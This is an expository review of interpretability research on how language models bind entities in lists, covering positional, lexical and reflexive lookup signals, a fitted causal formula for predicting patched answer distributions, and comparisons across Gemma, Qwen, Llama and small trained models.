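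To separate the effect of the number of groups from that of text length, they then padded the shorter lists with sentences that mention nothing the model would need to bind, until every prompt was as long as one with 20 groups. The padding shifted the shares slightly, but each list still behaved much like the unpadded list with the same number of groups, not like a list of 20. Over this range, then, the number of groups matters much more than the number of words.

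This also explains why the studies with two or three groups seemed to favour position so strongly, since almost every question concerned a group at one end of the list. Their findings were probably right for the lists they tested, but lists that short couldn't show where the behaviour would break down.

The form of the prompt may matter too. Tang and colleagues found that, in Gemma models, an instruction to remove an object from a box also lowered the scores of objects in other boxes. The effect varied with the position of the box in the question, and they compare it to the diffuse positional signal in binding. Most or all of this spread disappeared when they put two worked examples at the start of the prompt. The prompts that Gur-Arieh and colleagues print contain no worked examples, so adding some might make the middle of the U less blurred. However, Tang and colleagues measured removal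 rather than retrieval, and nobody seems to have tested whether worked examples have the same effect on TargetRebind.

### Filler text and recall from long contexts

The padding control covers only a modest range of lengths. In a separate experiment on the box task, Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated the groups in gemma-2-2b-it's prompts with filler drawn from 1,000 sentences such as "this is a known fact". They increased the filler in steps, up to 500 tokens between consecutive groups, which brought the prompt to about 10,000 tokens.

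The mixture stayed much the same even when filler made the prompt ten times as long in tokens, which agrees with Dai and colleagues' finding that filler words barely change a box's order ID. With still more filler, the lexical share fell and the positional and mixed shares rose slightly. The mixed answers still clustered around the positional index, but more loosely.

At 10,000 tokens, the curve was no longer a symmetrical U. The first group kept its positional signal, but the rest of the first half of the list had almost none, and the second half had more. The slight overall rise in the positional share therefore probably comes from the later groups. The model became worse at locating most early groups by position while its lookup by name was also losing influence.

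Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this combination might explain the "lost in the middle" effect, in which language models are less accurate when the information they need is near the middle of a long text. This is plausible, because a model with a vague positional signal and a weak lexical signal has little else to help it find the answer, at least when the target comes last and the reflexive lookup can't help.

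But the experiment doesn't test whether the change in signals causes the loss of accuracy. It measured the model's answers when signals conflict, and a signal that is overridden then may still be good enough when no other signal conflicts with it. In the lists of 20 without filler, for example, the model answers correctly even though position is badly blurred in the middle. The location of the blur also doesn't quite match that of the accuracy loss. At 10,000 tokens, the blur covers most of the first half of the list, whereas the loss is worst near the centre.

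A direct test would start with long prompts that the model gets wrong. The experimenter could run the same prompts without filler, where the signals are sharper, and take the activations at the entity tokens and the final token. These would then be patched into the long version just before retrieval. If the model then answered correctly, blurred signals would be a likely cause of the original mistake. If it still failed, the problem would more likely be in how the later layers search a long text.

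*Lost in the Middle* (2025) argues instead that the effect is a model's adaptation to two demands on its memory during training, since some text requires recent information and some requires information from much further back. When the researchers trained models from scratch on both kinds of task together, the weak middle emerged. Binding signals could still explain the effect, because training could produce the weak middle by shaping them. To connect the two accounts, researchers would have to measure the positional and lexical signals in models trained on each kind of task and check whether these signals change when the weak middle appears.

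## Can one formula predict the mixture?

If a model mixes three signals, knowing which group each one points to should be enough to predict how the model spreads its answers over the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues test this with a formula that takes the three indices and returns a probability for every group. The formula is a causal model that combines the three earlier ones, so an experimenter can patch $P$, $L$ and $R$ in it together.

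### The three terms

The formula gives each group $i$ a score, which stands for the model's score for the entity at the target place in that group:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

Softmax then turns the $n$ scores into probabilities.

The first term is the positional signal. $\mathcal{N}$ is the normal density, a bell curve with its peak at the group that the positional signal points to:

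$$\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-(i-i_P)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

A single weight, $w_{\text{pos}}$, multiplies the bell wherever it sits in the list. Its width does change along the list, according to a quadratic:

$$\sigma(i_P) = \alpha\Big(\frac{i_P}{n}\Big)^2 + \beta\,\frac{i_P}{n} + \gamma$$

A quadratic is about the simplest curve that can rise and then fall, so it lets the bell be narrow at both ends of the list and wide in the middle. The area under a normal density is always 1, so a wider bell also has a lower peak. Position can therefore have a weak effect in the middle of the list without a separate weight for each group.

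The lexical and reflexive terms are simpler. Each is one-hot, meaning that it raises one group's score and leaves the rest unchanged. In the lexical term, $\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\}$ equals 1 for the group that the name points to and 0 for every other group. The term's weight depends on which group that is, so $w_{\text{lex}}$ is a list of $n$ numbers, as is $w_{\text{ref}}$. With 20 groups, the formula has 44 parameters: 20 lexical weights, 20 reflexive weights, the positional weight and the three numbers in the quadratic.

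The formula has no term for how the signals affect one another. A name that points to group 7 adds the same amount to that group's score wherever the other two signals point. The signals compete only through the softmax, where raising one group's probability lowers the others'. This competition is enough to reproduce the boost that a name gets near the positional index, but not the way a pointer suppresses a nearby name.

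### A worked example

Suppose a list has five groups, and position points to group 3, the name to group 1 and the pointer to group 5. Let the weights be $w_{\text{pos}} = 10$, $w_{\text{lex}} = 3$ and $w_{\text{ref}} = 1$. These numbers are invented. Only the width of the bell differs between the two rows.

| Width of the bell | Group 1 (name) | Group 2 | Group 3 (position) | Group 4 | Group 5 (pointer) |
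|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

With the narrow bell, group 3 scores 3.99 and group 1 scores 3.54 (3 from the name and 0.54 from the tail of the bell), so the positional answer has the higher score. Doubling the width halves the peak to 1.99 and raises the tail at group 1 to 1.21. Group 1 now scores 4.21, well above group 3, although the name's weight is still 3.

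So the formula can produce the switch from position to name in the middle of the list by blurring position alone. The switch depends little on the bell getting shorter as it widens. If the peak stayed at 3.99, the name would still win at width 2, with a probability of 0.60, because the tail of the bell would add 2.42 to the name's group.

In an ordinary run, the name and the pointer would also lead to group 3. If the weights stayed the same, group 3's probability would be 0.96 even with the wide bell.

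### Fitting the formula

Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the weights to the results of TargetRebind patches. They used gemma-2-2b-it, the music task and lists of 20 groups, and ran 150 patches for every combination of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$. There are $20^3 = 8{,}000$ combinations, so each target place took about 1.2 million patches.

For each patch, they took the model's scores for the 20 candidate answers, one from each group, and applied a softmax to only those scores. They then averaged the 150 results for each combination into one distribution. The formula is meant to reproduce these 8,000 averages.

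The 8,000 combinations include 1,160 in which at least two signals point to the same group. The main patching experiments leave these out, but they can be included here because the formula predicts a whole distribution and doesn't have to attribute the answer to one signal. But only 20 of the combinations have all three signals pointing to the same group, as they do in an ordinary run, so the formula could be quite wrong about those without much effect on its score.

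Gur-Arieh and colleagues used 70% of the distributions to fit the weights and split the rest equally between validation and test sets. They used gradient descent with the Adam optimiser to reduce the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predicted and measured distributions. Training ran for at most 2,000 passes through the data, with early stopping after 200.

The formula has only 44 parameters and was fitted to 5,600 distributions, so it can't memorise much of its training data. But the test is easy if the split was random, because every value of $i_L$ in the test set also occurred about 280 times in training, with other values of $i_P$ and $i_R$. A good test score therefore shows that the weights work for new combinations of indices, but not that they work for a new task or a longer list.

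### How well it fits

The score is the Jensen-Shannon similarity (JSS). For a measured distribution $p$ and a predicted distribution $q$, let $m$ be their midpoint, $m_i = (p_i + q_i)/2$. Then

$$\text{JSS}(p,q) = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

It's 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they never give any probability to the same group.

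Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the full formula with versions that lack one or more signals, a uniform guess that gives every group 5%, and what they call the prevailing view, which puts all the probability on the positional index. They also tested a version that replaces the bell, which has four parameters, with the model's measured average scores, 20 for each of 20 positional indices. This version gives an upper bound on what a better-shaped positional term could achieve.

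| Version (Gemma, music task) | Target first | Target in the middle | Target last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full formula | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Measured scores instead of the bell | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| One-hot positional term instead of the bell | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
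| Bell only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Lexical term only | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Reflexive term only | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| All probability on the positional index | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Uniform | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula averages 0.95, compared with 0.44 for the prevailing view and 0.50 for the uniform guess. It comes within 0.02 of the version that uses measured positional scores, so the bell curve describes the blur in this model well.

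The losses from removing a term closely fit the word-order argument. When the target comes first, the loss is 0.26 without the reflexive term and 0.01 without the lexical term. When the target comes last, the loss is 0.02 without the reflexive term and 0.19 without the lexical term. Both terms matter for middle targets, the reflexive term somewhat more. For first-place targets, the bell alone does just as well as the bell with the lexical term, so the lexical term seems to add nothing there.

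At every target place, removing position worsens the fit most, by 0.27 or 0.28, even though position determines only about 20% of the answers in the middle of the list. The positional bell also accounts for the answers at both ends and for the mixed outcomes that cluster around the positional index, which no one-hot term can predict.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues' fitted lexical and reflexive weights for middle targets are lower at the start of the list, flat through the middle and higher again at the end, with the reflexive weights slightly larger overall. The positional bell curve is very narrow at first, widens in the middle and narrows towards the end. The rise in the lexical weights at the end is a little surprising, because the lexical signal had less effect at both ends in the box task. The tasks differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to treat one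 set of fitted weights as a general description of how models use names.

### How much of the gain comes from the blur?

Comparing 0.95 with 0.44 makes the older view look worse than it should. The version that scores 0.44 leaves out names and pointers, and it also treats position as perfectly precise. Correcting only the second fault, by using the bell curve for position alone, gives an average of 0.76. By this reckoning, about 60% of the improvement from 0.44 to 0.95 comes from treating position as blurred, and the rest comes from adding the other two signals.

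The answer changes if we add the signals in the other order. A formula with all three signals but a one-hot positional term averages 0.85, and blurring that term then adds only 0.10. Some of the jump from 0.44 to 0.85 may not come from the lexical and reflexive signals, though, because the three-signal formula also has an adjustable positional weight, so it doesn't have to put all its probability on one group. Testing a one-hot positional term with a fitted weight and no other signals would show how much of the jump the weight explains, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't report that test.

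The improvement can't be divided in a single correct way, since the effects of the blur and the other signals partly depend on each other. But a purely positional account that allows for imprecision scores much higher than 0.44, and it would be a fairer comparison, since Dai and colleagues had already found that the order signal had imprecise effects. This account still falls well short for first-place and last-place targets, where it scores 0.69 and 0.74, so there is still a case for additional signals. That case is weakest for middle targets, where the bell alone reaches 0.84.

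Several of the scores for the lexical and reflexive terms alone are below the uniform guess. A one-hot term with a freely fitted weight could always match the uniform guess at a weight of zero, so these versions must behave more like all-or-nothing guesses. It is therefore fair to compare them with the prevailing view at 0.44 but not with the bell at 0.76.

### Why position can score below a uniform guess

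It may seem absurd that a guess based on position scores lower than a guess based on nothing. The reason is how JSS treats confident predictions. If a prediction puts all its probability on group $k$, and the model gives that group probability $p_k$, the formula for JSS simplifies to

$$\text{JSS} = \frac{1}{2}\Big[(1+p_k)\log_2(1+p_k) - p_k\log_2 p_k\Big]$$

The score depends only on $p_k$. Everything the model puts on other groups counts as a total mismatch, even if it's next door.

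Suppose, as an invented example, that the patched model gives 25% to the positional index, 60% to the group the pointer leads to, and splits the other 15% evenly over the remaining 18 groups. A prediction that puts all the probability on the positional index scores 0.45, while a uniform guess scores 0.54 because it gives some probability to every possible answer. Yet the positional index is informative, since it has five times the probability of an average group.

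We can also solve the equation for $p_k$, which is about 0.24 when the score is 0.44. The average $p_k$ over combinations can't be lower than that, because the curve bends downwards, but it could be somewhat higher. So on average the patched model gives roughly a quarter or more of its probability to the exact group that position picks out.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence provides a useful check, because it has two directions that punish different mistakes:

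$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}, \qquad \text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The first is large when the prediction $q$ gives almost nothing to a group that the model often chooses. The second is large when the prediction gives probability to groups that the model almost never chooses. Lower is better for both. These are the averages over the three target places for Gemma on the music task:

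| Version | KL from model to prediction, $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ | KL from prediction to model, $\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Full formula | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| All probability on the positional index | 5.99 | 2.86 |
| Uniform | 2.37 | 5.30 |

The full formula is by far the best of the three in both directions, so its success doesn't depend on the choice of measure. The ranking of the other two does. In the first direction the uniform guess beats position, and in the second position beats the uniform guess. The claim that the prevailing view is worse than guessing is therefore partly a result of how JSS weighs the two kinds of mistake. (The 5.99 isn't very meaningful in itself. With true zeros in the prediction it would be infinite, so its size depends on whatever small number replaced them.)

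KL also shows a small effect that barely changes JSS. For last-place targets, removing the reflexive term lowers JSS only from 0.94 to 0.92, but it raises the first kind of KL from 0.26 to 0.61. So the patched model must sometimes give the counterfactual answer more probability than position and name can explain. Word order makes a pointer unlikely here. One possible explanation is that the finished answer has begun to arrive by the patched layer in some trials, since the formula would count a copied answer as reflexive. The effect is too small to undermine the main results, but the fitted reflexive weights for these targets may not measure a pointer at all.

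### Gemma and Qwen compared

Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the fitting on a sports task, with clauses like "Mary played hockey at the stadium". They also repeated it on both tasks in qwen2.5-7b-it. The table gives averages over the three target places, except in the two rows that name a single place.

| Version | Gemma, music | Gemma, sports | Qwen, music | Qwen, sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
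| Full formula | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Measured scores instead of the bell | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Without the reflexive term, target first | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Without the lexical term, target last | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Bell only | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| All probability on the positional index | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

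Within each model, the two tasks give almost the same results. The models differ most in how much the reflexive term matters. For first-place targets in the music task, removing it lowers the score by 0.26 in Gemma but only 0.08 in Qwen. Qwen relies more on position. In Qwen, putting all the probability on the positional index scores about the same as a uniform guess, and a score of 0.55 corresponds to about a third of the probability on the group at that index.

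Qwen and Gemma differ mainly in the pointer. The lexical term contributes nearly as much in Qwen as in Gemma when the target comes last, so Qwen doesn't simply use position more and everything else less. The pointer may differ because it needs an extra retrieval, but two models of different families and sizes aren't enough to establish the cause.

The formula also falls short for different reasons in the two models. In Gemma, the bell is almost as good as the measured positional scores. In Qwen, switching to the measured scores raises the average from 0.93 to 0.98, and in the music task it cuts the first kind of KL from about 0.33 to 0.07. Qwen is therefore better evidence than Gemma that three separate contributions add up, though it is worse evidence for the bell. A bell with one weight and a quadratic width evidently can't fit Qwen's positional signal. For example, it would have trouble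 if the signal were much sharper for the last group than for the one before it, because a quadratic can't change abruptly.

### What "95% agreement" means

In the abstract of their paper, Gur-Arieh and colleagues say that the causal model estimates next-token distributions "with 95% agreement", and in their talk they compare this figure with 44% for the prevailing view. The 95% is the average JSS of 0.95. It doesn't measure how often the formula predicts the language model's answer, or how accurate the language model is on unpatched prompts.

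A formula can have a JSS of 0.95 and still rank the wrong group first. For example, the JSS is 0.95 if the model splits its probability between two groups, 70% and 30%, and the formula predicts 44% and 56%. Most of the formula's predictions are probably closer than this, since the average may combine many small errors with a few large ones, but the score doesn't measure how often the formula identifies the most likely answer.

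The distributions are also averages over 150 patches, and an average can be much easier to predict than a single case. Suppose position points to group 10, and the model answers "group 9" with certainty on half of the prompts and "group 11" with certainty on the other half. A formula that predicts 50% for each matches the average perfectly and scores 1, but it scores 0.69 on any one prompt because it doesn't predict which answer the model will give. Scoring the same formula on individual patches would help show whether the real model behaves like this.

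The claim is also limited to the 20 candidate answers, because the softmax leaves out any probability that the patched model gives to other words, including the other entities in the same groups. If a patch made the model put half its probability on other words, the fitted distribution wouldn't show it. The high accuracy on ordinary prompts suggests that this rarely happens without a patch, but these scores don't measure how often it happens in patched runs.

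In the published results, the weights are fitted separately for each combination of two models, two tasks and three target places, which gives 12 sets of 44 numbers. Only the form of the equation stays the same. That is still a substantial result, because an equation with no interaction terms could easily have failed on 8,000 combinations of indices, yet it scores at least 0.92 in all 12 settings.

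A harder test would be to fit the weights on the music task and use them unchanged on the sports task. This might well work, because each model's scores on the two tasks are so similar, although similar scores can come from different weights. Extending the formula to a longer list would be more difficult. The width of the bell depends on $i_P/n$, so it can be computed for any list length, but the lexical and reflexive weights are sets of 20 values each, with none for a twenty-first group. Replacing each set with a smooth curve in $i/n$ would reduce the number of parameters and let the formula make predictions for list lengths it wasn't fitted on.

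## How much does the mixture depend on the model, the task and the training?

The fitted formula covers two models and two tasks. The patching experiments cover more ground, but unevenly:

| Experiment | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TargetRebind across models | Nine | Boxes and music |
| TargetRebind across tasks | gemma-2-2b-it and qwen2.5-7b-it | All ten |
| TargetRebind with varied phrasing | The same two | Boxes and music |
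| Fitted formula | The same two | Music and sports |
| Swaps at the entity tokens | gemma-2-2b-it | Boxes |

The nine models are Google's Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 3, 7, 32 and 72 billion, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion.

### What stays the same

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same U-shaped pattern for position in all nine models, and the mixed outcomes again clustered around the positional index. They conclude that language models have a "universal strategy" for these tasks.

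"Universal" is a strong word for a result from nine instruction-tuned transformers, all released in 2024 by three companies. The even mix of lexical and reflexive lookups for middle targets may rest on just the two models that did all ten tasks, because the caption to the nine-model results mentions only questions about the last entity in a group for the music task, and the box task has no middle entity. The test with an absent answer, which separates a pointer from a finished answer, was run only on gemma-2-2b-it. For the other eight models, the case for calling an answer reflexive depends on having chosen the right layer.

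The ten tasks vary the subject more than the structure. Most set a scene, such as a chemistry laboratory or a city transport system, and then describe who did what with which thing. The exception is a programming task, where each group is a Python dictionary with a variable, a person and a country. A typical question is which country is in variable b where the name is John. Finding the same pattern in this task is better evidence that it generalizes than finding it in another task that describes a scene, because the dictionaries have no verbs and separate the entities with colons, braces and quotation marks.

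Repeating one sentence pattern 20 times could also make the groups unusually easy to count. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore wrote 12 phrasings each for the boxes and music tasks and picked one at random for every group. For example, one object might be "stored in" a box while another "ended up in" one. The results barely changed in either model.

However, the printed phrasings all mention the object before the box. If the word-order argument is right, reversing the two would change the mixture. A list that mixed "the bottle is in box C" with "box A holds the pen" would be a much harder test. If the question asks which box an object is in, the lexical lookup should work for groups that mention the object first, and the reflexive lookup for those that mention the box first. The balance would then change between groups within a single prompt.

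### Does size matter?

In the Qwen2.5 models, position becomes more effective as the model grows. Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't explain this trend or report it for Gemma or Llama. Larger models have longer vectors and more attention heads, which may help them distinguish the middle group numbers, but that is a guess. The trend may also partly explain why Qwen relied more on position than Gemma in the fitted formula.

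TargetRebind requires access to a model's activations, so outside researchers can run it only on models with public weights. No published study appears to have tried it on a closed frontier model. If the Qwen2.5 trend continued, very large models would rely more on position than these nine do. But models differ in more than size, and a later generation of Qwen relies more on lexical lookup than Qwen2.5 does at about the same size.

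### Adding and removing objects

All of these prompts describe a situation that never changes. Tang and colleagues studied prompts that list seven boxes and then change their contents through instructions to put in, remove or move objects.

Tang and colleagues tested whether a model handles such a text by keeping a running record of every box. They trained probes on the final token of the prompt. In CodeLlama-13B, probes trained to identify the box for each mentioned object stayed below 30% accuracy (chance is about 12%). Probes trained only to detect whether an object was in the box named in the question reached nearly 90% (chance is 50%). The model seems to gather the information it needs once the question names a box. To find an added object, it then has to look back at the instruction that added it, much as it looks back at an ordinary list.

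Tang and colleagues used the patches with new objects discussed earlier to test whether descriptions and instructions share a positional signal. In one original prompt, the description began with the apple in Box 1 and the jade in Box 2. The instructions then put the map in Box 3 and the photo in Box 1, and the question asked what Box 1 contained. In the counterfactual, Box 1 came second in the description and first in the instructions, so a patched positional signal leads to the jade and the map.

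They then looked for a small set of directions in the final token's vector that could produce the effect alone. Directions chosen to redirect the described object (the jade) redirected the added object (the map) equally well, and vice versa. The result held in both Gemma-2-2B and CodeLlama-13B. Neither had been instruction-tuned in the way the nine models had, so the result also extends the evidence for a positional signal to another kind of model.

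Position worked better for the added objects than for the described ones. Tang and colleagues connect this with Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that position works well at the ends of a list, since the added objects come last. That is plausible, but the added objects also had less competition from similar sentences, because there were only two instructions to put something in a box and seven descriptions. Sorting the described objects by their place in the list would help test the explanation, because if the ends matter, position should also work well for the object in the first description.

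CodeLlama-13B isn't very good at this task. On related prompts with one added object, it gave a fully correct answer only about 19% of the time, because it usually named either the described objects or the added one but not both. The patching results cover only cases where the first object the model named was correct.

Removal seems to use a different mechanism. As the test with two pills suggested, the model marks the object's own token, which makes that word less likely as an answer for any box. This also leads to mistakes when the instruction makes no sense. If the hat was in Box 3 and the prompt said to remove it from Box 0, CodeLlama-13B wrongly treated the hat as gone from Box 3 in 84% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. When the prompt removed an object and later put it back, CodeLlama-13B still left it out in 62% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 1%.

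None of the three lookups includes a mark like this. They describe how a model finds an entity, so they need at least one more component for texts that cancel an earlier statement.

### Which signals survive a swap?

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) studied a simpler kind of update. In its example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The items in R and S are then swapped, so the correct answer to "What is in Box R?" is the sock.

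When Boxes R and S swap contents, a model could update its record right away, so that R now goes with the sock. Alternatively, it could keep the original labels and account for the swap only when it answers. Suppose R and the rabbit share label 0, S and the sock share label 1, and T and the toy share label 2. A model that keeps these labels would look for the object with label 1 when asked about Box R, and the object with label 0 when asked about Box S. It would still look for label 2 when asked about Box T, because the swap didn't involve that box.

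The results favour the second account. In Gemma 2 9B, information about the sock reached the final token directly from the place where the text first mentions it. Information about the boxes took effect mainly after the swap sentence. Patching the full stop at the end of that sentence, where an updated record should already exist, had less effect than patching the colon at the end of the prompt. Oh and Demberg also found that 38 of the 672 attention heads reached 89% accuracy with every other head replaced by its average output. The full model scored 100%, and random sets of 38 heads scored 34%.

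The objects therefore keep their original labels. To find out whether the labels encode order, Oh and Demberg took the attention heads that select a pair and averaged their queries and keys over 100 prompts with different words. Averaging leaves only what depends on the pair's place in the list. They then shifted the query, the keys or both from one place to another. If a head works by matching its query to the keys, shifting either alone should redirect its attention, and shifting both should cancel out. The table gives the share of prompts in which the head's strongest attention moved to the predicted pair.

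| Model | Query shifted | Keys shifted | Both shifted | Random shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 47% | 31% | 12% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4% | 14% | 8% | 8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1% | 30% | 34% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 36% | 27% | 12% |

Gemma 2 9B behaves as predicted, so a positional signal survives the swap in that model. In the Llama models, only shifting the keys has much effect, and shifting the query as well doesn't cancel it. Gemma 3 12B shows little effect of any kind by this measure. Oh and Demberg conclude that the models share a strategy but implement it differently. That may be right, but only one of the four models shows the matching clearly.

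Averaging over different words removes the names, so we still don't know whether a lexical signal survives. The binding test in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) has the same limitation, because it swaps average vectors between two pairs.

The model could also do this kind of update with names. It could replace the "R" in the question with "S" because of the swap, and then look up the object labelled "S". Oh and Demberg's other main test can't rule this out. They copied the heads' attention pattern from a prompt where Box S came first, and the score for the rabbit, the first object in the original prompt, rose by 6.79. But an attention pattern only records where a head attended, and a head that looked up Box S by name would also have attended to the first pair in that prompt. Copying its pattern would therefore favour the rabbit too. To separate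 the two explanations, an experimenter could add a swap to both prompts in TargetRebind and use at least four boxes.

### A small model that learns to bind

To see how training affects the mixture, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) varied the training of small models in *Seeing to Generalize*. They did this after noticing that learning to process images had apparently made a larger model better at retrieving information from lists of text. On a text-only retrieval task, Qwen3-8B scored 62.6%, while Qwen3-VL-8B, a version that also reads images, scored 76.0%.

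The small-scale task has two steps. The context pairs colours with shapes, for example "red circle, green triangle". A second list gives each shape an item, such as item b for the triangle and item a for the circle. The question names a colour, and the model has to return the item. For "red", it must go from red to circle, then from circle to item a. Both lists are in random order.

The model was a transformer with 12 layers and four attention heads per layer. Buzeta and colleagues trained it from scratch on text with up to eight objects, and it learned to answer these prompts perfectly. They then tested it on longer lists. An appendix describes a final stage that raises "context capacity" to 32 items, which probably means 32 different item labels, since the main text gives eight objects as the longest training list.

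They compared this model with three others. One continued training on text with 100 dummy tokens between consecutive pairs. Attention ignores these tokens, but they spread the pairs over a much wider range of positions. Another was trained on the same task with pictures of coloured shapes in place of the first list, and then on text again. The third had the image training and then more training with dummy tokens. All the scores are for text prompts.

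| Training | Accuracy on lists longer than eight | Main lookup in text |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2% | Positional |
| Text with dummy tokens | 57.5% | Positional, with some lexical |
| Images, then text | 69.5% | Lexical |
| Images, then text with dummy tokens | 83.6% | Lexical |

The last column comes from patches based on TargetRebind, applied to prompts with no more than eight objects. Buzeta and colleagues call the lexical lookup "symbolic", because "lexical" is an awkward term for matching parts of a picture. They warn that an answer can look reflexive because the model has already stored it, so they rely on the signal that appears at the earliest layer.

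The text-only model used almost nothing but position and still got every list of up to eight items right. So not every transformer develops a mixture of lookups, and the positional signal can stay sharp in a short list. Which lookups a model learns depends on what its training requires.

But the small model's positional lookup may differ from that of the large models. In its text prompts, every pair takes up exactly two tokens, so the third pair is always at the fifth and sixth tokens. The model could use token position instead of counting pairs. Buzeta and colleagues attribute its failures to unfamiliar positions, which fits this reading, as does the 20-point gain from dummy tokens. In pretrained models, by contrast, filler words barely change a group's order ID.

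### Three ways to get from red to item a

Buzeta and colleagues traced the computation with attention knockouts and probes and found three different circuits. In each one, the item token and the final token both receive a piece of information, and the model then selects the item whose piece matches the final token's.

The text-only models use a positional circuit:

1. The "red" in the question finds the "red" in the context and copies its position, the first pair. The final token copies this position from the question.
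2. The "circle" in the second list finds the "circle" in the context and copies its position, also the first pair. The token for item a copies this position from "circle".
3. The final token looks for the item marked "first pair" and finds item a.

The model never records that the circle is red. Probes could read a pair's position from its tokens, but they couldn't read the colour from the shape tokens. Blocking attention between colours and shapes did little harm to performance.

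Some of the models with image training use a circuit that matches colours:

1. The "circle" in the context takes in "red" from the word before it.
2. The "circle" in the second list finds the earlier "circle" and copies "red" from it. Item a then copies "red" from "circle".
3. The final token copies "red" from the question and looks for the item marked "red".

Others match shapes:

1. The "circle" in the context takes in "red", as before.
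2. Item a copies "circle" from the word next to it.
3. The "red" in the question looks for the shape marked "red" and copies "circle". The final token copies this and looks for the item marked "circle".

A model can learn either of these two circuits, depending on its random starting weights and its image encoder, the separate network that turns pictures into vectors. Both circuits count as lexical in a patching experiment, although one carries a colour to the final token and the other carries a shape. This is an example of the warning in CS 221M that different processes can make the same prediction.

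### Did the images cause the change?

Buzeta and colleagues attribute the change to the arbitrary layout of the pictures. In text, a pair has a definite place in a sequence, but a red circle can appear anywhere in an image. They argue that because position doesn't help, the model has to learn to match content.

This explanation seems incomplete. The order of the pairs in the text was random too, and the positional circuit still worked because it only needs the colour and the shape to share a position. They also share one in a picture, so the model could find the red part of the image, find the circular part, and check that they are in the same place. This may be harder when an object covers several parts of a grid, but random placement doesn't prevent it.

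Another possibility is that the image encoder does some of the binding. It could already recognise objects before the experiment, and its vector for a part of the picture can contain both the colour and the shape. The model then receives "red" and "circle" in the same token, whereas in text the lexical circuits have to combine them. Showing grey shapes with a patch of colour next to each could test this. The layout would still be arbitrary, but no single token would have to hold both features.

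A bigger problem is that the models with image training also had other training. According to the appendix, Buzeta and colleagues started the image stage from the model already trained with dummy tokens. Before showing it any images, they also trained it on an easier task, naming the shape for a colour or the colour for a shape. They then trained it on images, then on a mixture of images and text, and finally on more text.

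The model that scored 69.5% therefore had the same dummy-token training as the one that scored 57.5%, plus everything that came after. The colour-and-shape exercise is an obvious candidate for explaining the difference, because it directly rewards the model for linking colour and shape. A model could do the exercise by position, so the exercise might encourage another kind of lookup but doesn't require it. The missing comparison is with a model that gets the exercise and an equal amount of further training on text, without any pictures.

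The 12-point gap between those two models is also uncertain. Their standard errors are 6.8 and 3.3 points, so the gap is only about 1.6 standard errors if we treat the runs as independent, while the gap between 37.2% and 69.5% is about six. The change in lookup is more consistent than the accuracy, since all four text-only runs were positional and all 11 usable runs with images were lexical. Something in the longer training therefore reliably changes how the model binds, but the experiment doesn't show that the images are the cause.

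### Text and vision versions of Qwen

Buzeta and colleagues also patched three pairs of released models, using the code and task setup from Gur-Arieh and colleagues. Each pair has a text model and a vision version with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each model, they divided the lexical share of the answers by the positional share at the layer where patching had the greatest effect. The last two columns convert this ratio into the percentage of lexical and positional answers that were lexical.

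| Generation | Text ratio | Vision ratio | Lexical percentage, text | Lexical percentage, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 | 1.383 | 1.499 | 58% | 60% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.218 | 1.282 | 55% | 56% |
| Qwen 3 | 1.819 | 2.463 | 65% | 71% |

The vision version is more lexical in all three pairs, but in Qwen 2 and 2.5 the difference is only one or two percentage points. Buzeta and colleagues don't report error margins for these ratios, so the two smaller gaps could be noise. Only Qwen 3 shows a substantial change, and it's also the generation where the vision version had the largest accuracy advantage. This fits their account, but three pairs are too few to establish a relationship.

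The comparison is also limited because it uses a single layer for both models in each pair (22 for Qwen 2 and 2.5, and 28 for Qwen 3). If the extra training moved part of the retrieval a layer earlier or later, the ratio at that layer could change even if the model's overall use of names and positions didn't.

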